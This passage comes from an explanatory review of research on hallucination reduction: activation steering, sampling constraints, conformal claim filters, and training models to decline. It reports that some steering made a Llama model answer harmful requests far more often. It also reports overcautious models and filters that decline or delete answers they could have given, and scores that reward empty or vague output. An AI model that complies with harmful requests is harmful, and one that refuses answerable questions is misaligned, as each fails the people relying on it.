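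*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counts the correct answers lost to layer contrast, which most studies leave out. It tests 24 settings on 200 questions that a model confidently gets wrong and 200 that it confidently gets right. A setting is acceptable only if the model keeps at least 97% of its right answers. Within that limit, the best settings gained a net 2 to 4 answers. One setting on Mistral-7B corrected 3 errors but lost 6 right answers. With a stronger contrast, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model kept only 1% of its right answers. Confident errors are the hardest to correct, so this test may understate the benefit on questions where the model is less confident.

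### Inference-time intervention

Steering acts earlier, on the model's internal activations. The best-known early example, inference-time intervention, works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models that other researchers had trained from LLaMA.

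Li and colleagues paired the TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, fed the pairs to the model and recorded the output of every head. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones by that output alone. Most heads did little better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the 48 best heads. For each of these, they calculated the average output for true answers and the average for false ones, and took the direction from the false average to the true one. While the model writes, the method adds a fixed push in that direction at every token:

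new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and α is the strength that the developer chooses.

As the strength rose, the models' answers became more truthful but were more often "I have no comment". The combined score for truth and informativeness therefore rose to a peak and then fell. Li and colleagues chose a strength of 15 after weighing several measures. The table shows how this kind of intervention affected each model. The informativeness figures are the combined score divided by the truthfulness score. Perplexity, a rough stand-in for fluency, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens.

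| Model | Truthful, before and after | Informative, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32% → 49% | 97% → 89% | 8.7 → 11.9 |
| Alpaca | 33% → 67% | 99% → 98% | 12.9 → 18.5 |
| Vicuna | 56% → 89% | 93% → 84% | 13.9 → 28.8 |

Vicuna became the most truthful of the three, but its perplexity doubled. Li and colleagues also tested a cruder version that applied the intervention to individual activations instead of whole attention heads. LLaMA-7B was more truthful with this version than with the standard one under the same test conditions (55% against 45%), but its perplexity rose to about 55. A developer who looked only at truthfulness would have chosen the version that badly damaged the model's writing.

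Prompting was simpler than the intervention and worked better. Showing LLaMA-7B a few sample questions with true answers raised its combined score from 30.5% to 49.5% with no apparent loss of informativeness, while the intervention raised it to 43.5%. Using both gave 51.4%.

The intervention also improved accuracy on other tests of knowledge. With the directions from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its accuracy at ranking a true answer above a false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia questions.

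Li and colleagues recommend that users set the strength of the intervention by trial and error, based on how concerned they are about false answers. But because the intervention is the same at every token, a developer can also build it permanently into the model's weights. Like a fixed confidence threshold, it then applies equally to all users, including those who don't need it, such as novelists.

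Later studies found the same loss of informativeness, but also ways to reduce it. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), a newer Llama model became steadily more truthful and less informative as the steering strength and the number of steered heads increased. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares several methods on TruthfulQA. Adding a fixed vector improved the combined score by 13% but made answers noticeably less informative. Two methods from control theory, which adjust the steering as the text is generated, scored well without this loss. The loss therefore seems to come largely from steering with the same strength everywhere, and developers can probably avoid much of it by using a method that adapts.

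### Reducing randomness within a sentence

Factual-nucleus sampling leaves the model's internals alone and changes only how much chance enters the choice of token. Ordinary nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a fixed share p, such as 0.9. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argued that chance does more harm late in a sentence. Almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" few continuations are true. They therefore shrink the share with each token t and reset it when a new sentence begins:

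p_t = max( ω, p × λ^(t−1) )

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the share is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards.

The constraint reduced factual errors but made the text less varied and more repetitive. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of names and other specific items that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. A diversity score, based on how many different four-word sequences the model produced, fell from 0.88 to 0.55, and repetition rose from 0.2% to 7.1%. Greedy decoding, which removes chance entirely, brought the share of items missing from the article slightly lower, to 39.9%, but its diversity was only 0.05 and its repetition 33.1%. Lower diversity is more noticeable to a user who asks for ten different slogans than to one who wants a single factual paragraph.

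However, less random decoding can lower the error rate without making the model claim less. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), it cut the share of claims without support on the web by 35% to 74%, while the answers made about as many claims as before. The experimenters chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, so these figures are an upper limit on what a working product could achieve.

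### Length, reasoning and political opinions

Some of the clearest evidence on how these constraints affect answer length comes from models that describe images. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) finds that one steering method shortens descriptions because it makes the token that ends the answer more likely. A shorter description has fewer places for an error, so some of the apparent gain in accuracy comes from leaving text out. Another method left length unchanged or slightly increased it.

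A constraint can also harm text generated after it is lifted. *CONCOR* (2026) takes openings that image-describing models wrote under four contrastive methods and continues them with ordinary decoding. The continuations contained more hallucination after each of the four kinds of opening than after an ordinary one. The largest increase was from 21.3% to 23.3%. The effect is small, but a test that scores only the first sentence would miss it.

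General ability seems to survive moderate steering. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better truthfulness scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with little change on a small benchmark of general skills. *Steer2Edit* (2026) tests mathematics, code and common sense in the same two model families. Its method, which edits parts of the model's weights, produced more truthful models than three alternatives at a similar level of performance on those tests.

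The widest check is *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested many behaviours the methods weren't meant to change. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 percentage points on average, but the benefit was unreliable. Two methods improved Llama's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia facts by about half, while no method worked well on Gemma or Qwen.

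The models' political opinions shifted much more than their reasoning did. Siu and colleagues asked each model to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning statement. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' choices by as much as 25% to the right and 28% to the left. When the aim was to stop answers from contradicting a supplied document, Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. A developer who tested only accuracy and reasoning would miss this side effect.

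Siu and colleagues normally discarded any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests too much. Without this filter, steering was more effective, but its unintended effects often more than doubled. Results from filtered settings may therefore understate the side effects a developer would see after increasing the steering strength until the errors stop.

### Weaker refusal of harmful requests

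Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a model more truthful can also make it more willing to help with harmful requests. They applied inference-time intervention and a related method, TruthX, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods made the model more truthful, but they also made it comply more often with requests from AdvBench and StrongReject, two test sets that include requests for malware and scams.

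They then trained a single steering direction and varied its strength. A classifier judged whether each answer to a harmful request was unsafe.

| Strength towards truth | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
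| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to a strength of 2, the model kept refusing unsafe requests, but its truthfulness hardly improved. At a strength of 3, accuracy was about 6 points above the starting level, but the model gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the requests in one set and two fifths in the other. A developer could add a separate safety filter to compensate, but the filter would also block some safe content by mistake.

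Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the effect to attention heads that carry signals for both hallucination and refusal. They separate the two signals with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into simpler features, and then keep further training from altering the refusal features. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on common-sense questions in this way, it gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of AdvBench requests, compared with 2.9% after a standard form of light training. It scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA and about one point lower on average across seven other tests. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the rate of unsafe answers was 4% with their method and 55% with the standard one.

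This is good evidence that the two signals can be separated during training. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not apply the remedy to the steering methods that caused the original problem, so it is unclear whether those methods could keep their gains in truthfulness without weakening refusals. Siu and colleagues saw a related effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused harmful requests less consistently after it was steered against one kind of hallucination.

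### Small models and short answers

Nearly all of these experiments use models whose weights anyone can download, because the methods need access to a model's layers. Most of the models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 72 billion. LLaMA-7B answered fewer than a third of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully before any intervention, which left plenty of room for improvement. A strong current model makes fewer such errors, so the same intervention might reduce its fluency just as much while improving its truthfulness less. The failure of DoLa on newer models suggests this, but confirming it would require tests on the leading commercial systems.

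TruthfulQA's questions are also narrow, mostly testing whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They reveal little about performance on obscure facts, such as a little-known chemist's date of death, which changing the model's activations can't supply if the model never learned them. The benchmark's scores also don't separate hedged answers from plain ones. An intervention could add "possibly" and "some people believe" to many answers without changing either score much, so these experiments leave the effect on hedging largely unmeasured.

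Many studies use only the multiple-choice version, in which the model ranks ready-made answers instead of writing its own. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that such tests can hide damage to the model's output. A model might rank the true answer first but still ramble, repeat itself or stop too early when writing. Even when studies test written answers, these are usually only a sentence or two long. In a long report, a constraint that acts on every token is applied hundreds of times and could do harm each time. Stories and role-play, where users often want false sentences, need separate experiments.

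### Intervening only when needed

One way to limit the damage is to replace only the answers that seem wrong. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) finds that applying DoLa to every answer can spoil those that were already right. It proposes generating an answer normally first, then checking it with a detector that reads the model's activations. If the detector flags the answer, the system generates another with DoLa or random sampling, and abstains if the detector flags that one too.

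In Siu and colleagues' tests, steering only on requests that resembled a set of target cases usually reduced hallucination the most and had few extra side effects, although it did not prevent the loss of refusals in Llama. Selective methods depend heavily on their detectors, which face the same base-rate problem as claim filters. Users still see any error the detector misses, and the system needlessly rewrites or withholds any correct answer the detector flags.

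## Experiments on filters that delete doubtful claims

A claim filter can judge whole statements, unlike a constraint on the next token. The most studied design, Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality, has a statistical guarantee, which is rare among truthfulness constraints. The developer chooses an error level, α, and under certain assumptions, at most that share of filtered answers will contain a false claim.

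### How the filter sets its threshold

Like other claim filters, a conformal filter splits the draft into claims, scores each one and keeps those that score above a threshold. A language model then joins the remaining claims into readable text.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for the splitting and joining and tried two practical scoring methods. In model-confidence scoring, GPT-4 rates its own confidence in each claim from 0 to 1. In frequency scoring, GPT-4 answers the question five more times, and a claim's score depends on how many of the new answers support it. Frequency scoring looked more promising in their tests.

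The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of answers in which someone has already checked every claim. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all its false claims. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. (An answer with no false claims needs no threshold and goes at the bottom of the order.) The developer sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

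k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of calibration answers and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is then

P(every claim that the filter keeps is true) ≥ 1 − α

If k is larger than n, no calibration value is high enough, so the threshold is infinite (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, 2026) and the filter deletes every claim.

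The guarantee assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee fails if users start asking about different subjects or the developer replaces the model that writes the drafts.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has nine calibration answers, and their highest-scoring false claims have these scores:

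0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.93

With α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.71. With α = 0.1, k is 9, so the threshold is the ninth value, 0.93. The filter now receives the five-claim biography of Helena Brandvold, the invented chemist:

| Claim | True? | Score | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Norwegian chemist | Yes | 0.96 | Kept | Kept |
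| She worked in Bergen | Yes | 0.84 | Kept | Deleted |
| She won a national science prize in 1952 | No | 0.66 | Deleted | Deleted |
| She wrote her thesis on fish oils | Yes | 0.55 | Deleted | Deleted |
| She died in 1979 | No | 0.40 | Deleted | Deleted |

Both settings remove both errors, but the stricter one also deletes a true claim, so the extra strictness doesn't help the user in this case.

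The biography's highest-scoring false claim is at 0.66, although the filter can't identify that claim as false. If the ten answers are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the calibration values. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the eighth calibration value, so a threshold at that value removes every false claim at least 80% of the time.

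At α = 0.1, a single calibration answer sets the threshold. If its false claim had scored 0.97 instead of 0.93, the filter would have deleted the whole biography. At α = 0.05, k is 10, but there are only nine calibration answers, so the filter would delete every answer. With a 95% target, the filter needs at least 19 calibration answers before it can keep anything.

The guarantee covers whole answers, so with α = 0.2, one answer in five may still contain one or more false claims. It also holds only on average over possible questions and calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on 25 answers and tested on 25 others, the share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer with one small calibration set could easily miss the target by that much.

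### How much text survived in the first tests

Mohri and Hashimoto manually checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections. On biographies, about a quarter of the unfiltered answers were free of errors. The filter raised the share of error-free answers to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth of the claims.

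Most of the filtered biographies were shorter but still informative. The one for Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching. The filter deleted the entire draft about a Colombian high jumper, so the user would have seen a message that the system was uncertain about the details and a recommendation to use a search engine.

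### Empty answers that count as correct

An answer with no claims has no false claims, so conformal factuality counts it as a success. Let N be the event that the filter keeps at least one claim, and S the event that every claim it keeps is supported. Then

P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(S | N)

The first term, 1 − P(N), is the share of empty answers, which all count as successes. The rest is the share of answers that are non-empty and fully supported. Suppose a filter empties 90% of answers, and half of the remaining answers contain an error. Then P(S) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the filter meets a 95% target even though half of its non-empty answers contain an error.

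Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that searches Wikipedia in up to three rounds, each building on the last, and then filters the answer. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions at the 95% target, 96.43% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported, but 90.3% of all answers were empty.

| Target | Answers that keep a claim | Fully supported among these |
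|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 85% | 46.4% | 74.3% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 92.5% | 20.6% | 73.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

Raising the target from 85% to 95% removed nearly four fifths of the remaining answers, and the rest were no more reliable. The headline figure improved only because of empty answers. The last row is based on about three answers in each test, so small differences between rows mean little, but a filter that worked well would still produce a clear rise down the last column.

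### GPT-6 Luna on search questions

A newer model did better but still lost most of its answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna in a system where the model decides whether to search again or stop. The table below shows the results for Natural Questions. The last two columns are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying published figures that are averages over many tests.

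| Target | Answers that keep a claim | Fully supported among these | Questions with a fully supported answer | Questions with a flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65.33% | 65% | 35% |
| 80% | 79.27% | 78.06% | 62% | 17% |
| 85% | 63.03% | 82.23% | 52% | 11% |
| 90% | 51.37% | 84.53% | 43% | 8% |
| 92.5% | 35.77% | 86.15% | 31% | 5% |
| 95% | 17.23% | 89.14% | 15% | 2% |

At the 95% target, 89.14% of the answers that reached the user were fully supported, compared with 65.33% without a filter. But the filter left at least one claim in only 17.23% of answers, so the share of questions that received a fully supported answer fell from about 65% to about 15% (0.1723 × 0.8914 ≈ 0.15).

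For every 100 questions, the strictest filter reduced flawed answers by about 33 and fully supported ones by about 50. That is a net benefit only if a flawed answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a supported one does good. The 80% target gave a much better trade-off, with about 17 fewer flawed answers and about 3 fewer supported ones, but it also deleted 37% of the claims, so many of the supported answers were shorter. Tightening the target from 92.5% to 95% led to about 15 fewer supported answers and 3 fewer flawed ones.

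These figures come from only 60 questions. Rehman and Yeh split them at random into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times on the same answers. With 30 calibration cases, k is 30 at the 95% target, so the worst case sets the threshold, as in the nine-answer example. A larger calibration set would make the threshold depend less on one answer, and might preserve more text.

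GPT-6 Luna also judged whether the claims in its own answers were supported, and any claim it labeled irrelevant or unverifiable counted as a failure. The "flawed" answers therefore include ones with true claims that the retrieved passages didn't confirm.

The scoring method probably accounts for some of the loss. The filter multiplies each retrieved passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, then takes the highest product as the claim's score. This measures whether the claim and the passage are about the same thing, which is a weak test of truth. If a passage says a woman died in 1981, the claim "She died in 1979" is nearly as similar to it as the correct claim is.

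### Measures of usefulness

Counting non-empty answers still misses vacuous output, such as "Helena Brandvold was a chemist" in reply to a question about when she died. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, proposed four measures that standard scores leave out:

- Non-empty rate: the share of outputs that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality: the share of non-empty outputs in which every claim is true.
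- Sufficient correctness: the share of outputs with enough correct information to recover the answer.
- Conditional sufficient correctness: the same share, counting only questions for which the unfiltered draft was already sufficient.

The last measure isolates the filter's damage, since a filter can't add information that the draft lacked. If 80 of 100 drafts are sufficient and 40 remain so after filtering, sufficient correctness is 40%, and conditional sufficient correctness is 50% because the filter made half of the sufficient drafts insufficient.

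Chen and colleagues applied these measures to biographies, MATH and Natural Questions, with models from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. They gave the drafting model a reference text with the information it needed, so a lack of knowledge could not explain an empty output. At high targets, many outputs were still empty or vacuous, and every scoring method they compared on biographies kept only a limited share of the true claims.

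### Scoring by entailment or model confidence

Chen and colleagues also compared model-confidence scoring with entailment scoring. An entailment model is a small program trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It can compare a claim with the whole reference text or with each sentence. A conservative sentence-by-sentence version rejects a claim if any sentence contradicts it.

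On biographies, the entailment model that read the whole reference text matched or beat much larger language models that rated their confidence. It has 184 million parameters and needs about 29 times less computation per call than gpt-oss-20b, one of those larger models, though Chen and colleagues put the saving at more than 100 times. Results on MATH were mixed, and filtering by model confidence kept more true claims and left fewer outputs empty. This may be because the reference texts for MATH contained background knowledge, and a correct solution step need not follow directly from it.

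Larger language models weren't reliably better at scoring claims. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the one with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers about as well as the one with 32 billion. Asking a model for a numerical rating worked better than asking it for true or false, and averaging several ratings helped. Asking it to reason step by step before rating a claim did not reliably help.

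Entailment scoring depends on having the right source. These experiments supplied it, but a deployed system has to find it. If the search returns the wrong page, an entailment model has no basis for marking a true claim as supported.

The labels are also less certain than a 95% target suggests. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to judge whether claims were true, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77% of the time. The students agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the worst calibration answer sets the threshold, a single high-scoring true claim mislabeled as false can raise the threshold for every user.

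### When new questions differ from the calibration set

Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on the GPT-4 output that Mohri and Hashimoto had checked by hand, then applied them to drafts from smaller open models. The share of error-free outputs often fell below the target, especially at high targets and on MATH. Some entailment scorers still met the target with one Qwen3 model but kept far fewer true claims, and they did worse with a Llama model. A developer who updates the model therefore needs to check a new set of answers before relying on the guarantee again.

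Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the drafts with distractors. GPT-5-nano wrote these as plausible hallucinations and rewrote any that it didn't think it might have produced itself. The share of error-free outputs dropped sharply as the proportion of distractors rose. On MATH, the drop was sharp even at 10%, perhaps because a changed number is hard to notice.

Adding distractors to the calibration set restored the guarantee when there were at least as many as in the test. But it also raised the threshold and left many more outputs empty. Errors in real drafts may not be this well disguised, so the test probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. It does show that when a scorer can't tell good claims from bad ones, the filter can meet its target only by deleting both kinds.

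The guarantee can also fail for some users while holding on average. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for biographies of thousands of people and grouped them by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. With one threshold for everyone, answers about little-known people met the standard less often. The paper's method adjusts the threshold to the subject, which makes reliability about equal across groups. It keeps more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, so a user who asks about a minor chemist gets a more reliable answer that contains even less information.

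### Weaker guarantees for fuller answers

Cherian and colleagues also proposed letting the guarantee vary between answers. Their filter aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports how likely the result is to be free of errors, rather than deleting text until every answer meets the same target. It predicts a suitable error level from features of the question and draft, using a separate set of checked answers.

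In one example, the filters were applied to an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter with a fixed 90% target deleted almost the whole answer. An adaptive filter kept nearly all of it, with a stated probability of 63% that it contained no false claim. Across the medical questions tested, the adaptive filter's stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and were well calibrated.

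This avoids empty answers by giving up the fixed standard. By the formula for the penalty behind a threshold, a 63% chance of being right justifies an answer only if an error does less than 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a right answer does good. Many people would consider wrong medical advice more harmful than that. Unlike a blank answer, the stated probability lets them make that judgement, but they would have to read it and act on it.

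A second improvement is to make the scores better without changing the target. Cherian and colleagues combined four scoring methods and weighted them to keep as many claims as possible. At a 90% target, the combined score kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for frequency scoring alone. The gain did not reduce reliability, but the filter still deleted most of the claims.

The scores were worse at picking out errors in biographies. Cherian and colleagues had to allow up to three false claims in each biography to keep 80% of the claims with a meaningful guarantee. That might be acceptable in a list of holiday ideas, but it is much less strict than a rule against stating falsehoods.

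### Steps that depend on each other

Deleting a claim from a biography usually leaves the other claims intact, but deleting a step from a mathematical argument can make the next step meaningless. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) show this in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* with a problem about points on a straight line. The ordinary filter deleted a step that calculated a slope but kept the following one, which began by "setting these equal". Each remaining step was true, but a reader couldn't follow the argument.

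GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and the filter keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that the step depends on. The filter then calibrates on whole groups of steps, counting a group as correct only if each step is true and follows from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it. Even under this stricter standard, it kept close to 80% of the claims on MATH at 90% factuality, and nearly 90% at 85% factuality. The ordinary filter missed its target under that standard and kept fewer claims for the same reliability.

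A filtered solution can keep most of its steps and still lack the final answer. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. The other 36% contained only correct parts of a solution, which might help a student but not someone who needs the result.

Those pieces can give the model a useful starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered text back to GPT and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a 95% target, its error rate on the problems fell from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% when they used text from the ordinary filter. This second attempt replaces some of what the filter deleted, but the guarantee doesn't cover the new text.

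### Less specific claims instead of deletions

Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows any sequence of increasingly cautious versions of an answer, as long as the last one claims nothing. A filter could therefore make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it, for example by changing "she died in 1979" to "she died in the second half of the twentieth century".

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers into sets, each contained in the next. It then writes a claim broad enough to cover a whole set. For example, if the sampled years of death were 1976, 1979 and 1981, the claim might be that the person died between 1975 and 1985. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) gives the model one claim at a time with a confidence score and tells it to remove or soften any uncertain detail.

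For many users, an approximate date is better than none. But a filter can also make a precise claim safe by making it so vague that it tells the user almost nothing. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which proposes another filter of this type, warns that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy. It recommends reporting how much detail the filter keeps as well as how many claims have support. Otherwise a test could reward vague text, just as P(S) rewards empty text.

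### Why the cost differs by task

The differences depend partly on how far the model's unfiltered reliability is from the target. GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were fully supported 85.33% of the time. This already exceeded the 80% target, so the filter kept 98% of the claims. At the 95% target, it kept 43% of the claims, and 51% of answers still had some content. That was three times the share on Natural Questions, where the unfiltered model was much less reliable.

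However, filters don't always keep more of a better model's text. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-6 Luna, gave fully supported answers to only 66.8% of the trivia questions before filtering. Yet at the 95% target, the filter kept some content in 60% of its answers, more than it did for GPT-6 Luna. A strong model makes fewer errors, but the threshold at a strict target depends on the few errors that score highest. Like the base-rate problem, this can offset the benefit of a better model.

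The effect of deleting claims also depends on the form of the answer. A biography has many claims that are useful separately, so losing half of them leaves a shorter but still useful biography. A search question often has one claim that answers it, and the rest are of little use without it. Mathematics is in between, since a partial solution may help, but only if its steps still connect. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried their dependency graphs on biographies and got nonsense, because the facts of a person's life don't follow from one another in a fixed order.

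The choice of scorer can matter as much as the task. With Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency scoring, about 93% of GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions were error-free, and about three quarters of the claims remained. In Rehman and Yeh's study, GPT-6 Luna kept only 36% of its claims with similarity scores and a 90% target. The two studies also used different questions and labelled claims differently. For instance, Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective statements, while Rehman and Yeh rejected anything that the retrieved passages didn't support. A developer therefore can't predict from a 90% target alone what share of claims the filter will delete, and would have to measure it with the same model, scorer and kind of question that the product will use.

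## Experiments on training and instructing models to decline

A claim filter edits a draft the model has already written, but developers can also train or prompt the model to reply "I don't know" instead of attempting an answer. This usually makes the model also decline questions it would have answered correctly.

Safety training also causes false refusals, such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, but for a different reason. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) points out that people draw the line between harmful and harmless requests, while the line between known and unknown questions depends on the model. The same safety labels can therefore be used for many models, whereas knowledge labels are valid only for the model tested. Most abstention experiments use harmless questions about trivia, science or mathematics, so nearly all the refusals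 they record are knowledge-based.

### Labelling what a model knows

To build the training data, researchers give a model questions with known answers. They keep the answers to the questions it gets right and replace the rest with "I don't know". They then train the model on the whole set.

Whether a question is labeled known or unknown depends on how many tries the model gets. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) allows one. Yang and colleagues' simplest method allows ten and counts the question as known if at least one succeeds. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows 256 and labels a question unknown only if they all fail. A question that a model gets right 10% of the time would be labeled unknown 90% of the time with one try, about 35% of the time with ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and almost never with 256.

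In its main form, R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in the training text and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. On questions with no valid answer, such as those about made-up concepts, the trained models refused 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy only over the questions a model answered, which can't show whether it refused too often.

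### The over-conservativeness score

Yang and colleagues proposed a direct measure of the problem. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training that it declines afterwards. A second score, prudence, covers the questions that the model failed before and still doesn't answer correctly, and gives the share it now declines. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness. These are the results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA:

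| Method | Over-conservativeness | Prudence | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Instruction only | 12.5% | 33.8% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| "I don't know" labels | 9.9% | 47.7% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Labels plus stated confidence | 10.7% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Separate label for each of ten tries | 15.9% | 67.7% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

Training models to decline worked better than instructing them to. The instruction lost more correct answers than most of the trained versions and prevented fewer errors. The figures in the accuracy column are slightly high because they include correct answers that the model gave while also saying it couldn't answer.

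The honesty score doesn't measure usefulness well. A model that declines everything gets 50%, the same as one that never declines. The score also doesn't account for how many questions each percentage covers. The original model answered about 74 of every 100 questions correctly. Separate labels have a higher honesty score than stated confidence, even though they led to about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only about 2 fewer wrong ones.

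The model trained with separate labels was more cautious on unfamiliar material. On a subset of Natural Questions, it declined 24% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. On other tasks, such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the model's helpfulness at 8.56 out of 10, compared with 8.62 before training. The training therefore seems to have reduced usefulness mainly on factual questions.

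### Why trained models decline too much

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which training a model on "I don't know" answers cut its accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%.

Similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may correctly name the capital of Mali but not that of Chad, although its internal activations for the two questions are almost identical. Training it to answer one and decline the other may make it decline both.

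"I don't know" labels also go out of date, because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. After a short round of training on questions the model already knew well, its probability of answering correctly rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below 50%. Many of these questions' "I don't know" labels would have taught the model to decline questions it was learning to answer. On TriviaQA the share was only 12% to 23%, so outdated labels probably matter less there.

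Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, drops "unknown" questions on which the model is improving. It then selects, from the remaining questions, the known ones with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers. The table compares CRaFT with other methods for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
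| Instruction only | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary "I don't know" training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the method it was meant to correct. Zhu and colleagues still rank it higher because of how they calculate the score. They multiply the share of wrong answers by the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, then subtract the result from the share of right answers. On TriviaQA that ratio is about 2, so each error avoided makes up for two right answers lost. A model that declined questions at random would score zero. CRaFT scored 21.5 on TriviaQA but only 0.4 on Natural Questions, which wasn't in its training data, so it did barely better there than declining at random.

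Needless refusals account for only some of the lost answers, since ordinary fine-tuning, with no "I don't know" examples, also reduced correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%. In the refusal training data, four out of five examples taught the model to decline, which may also have made it more cautious.

### When refusing everything pays

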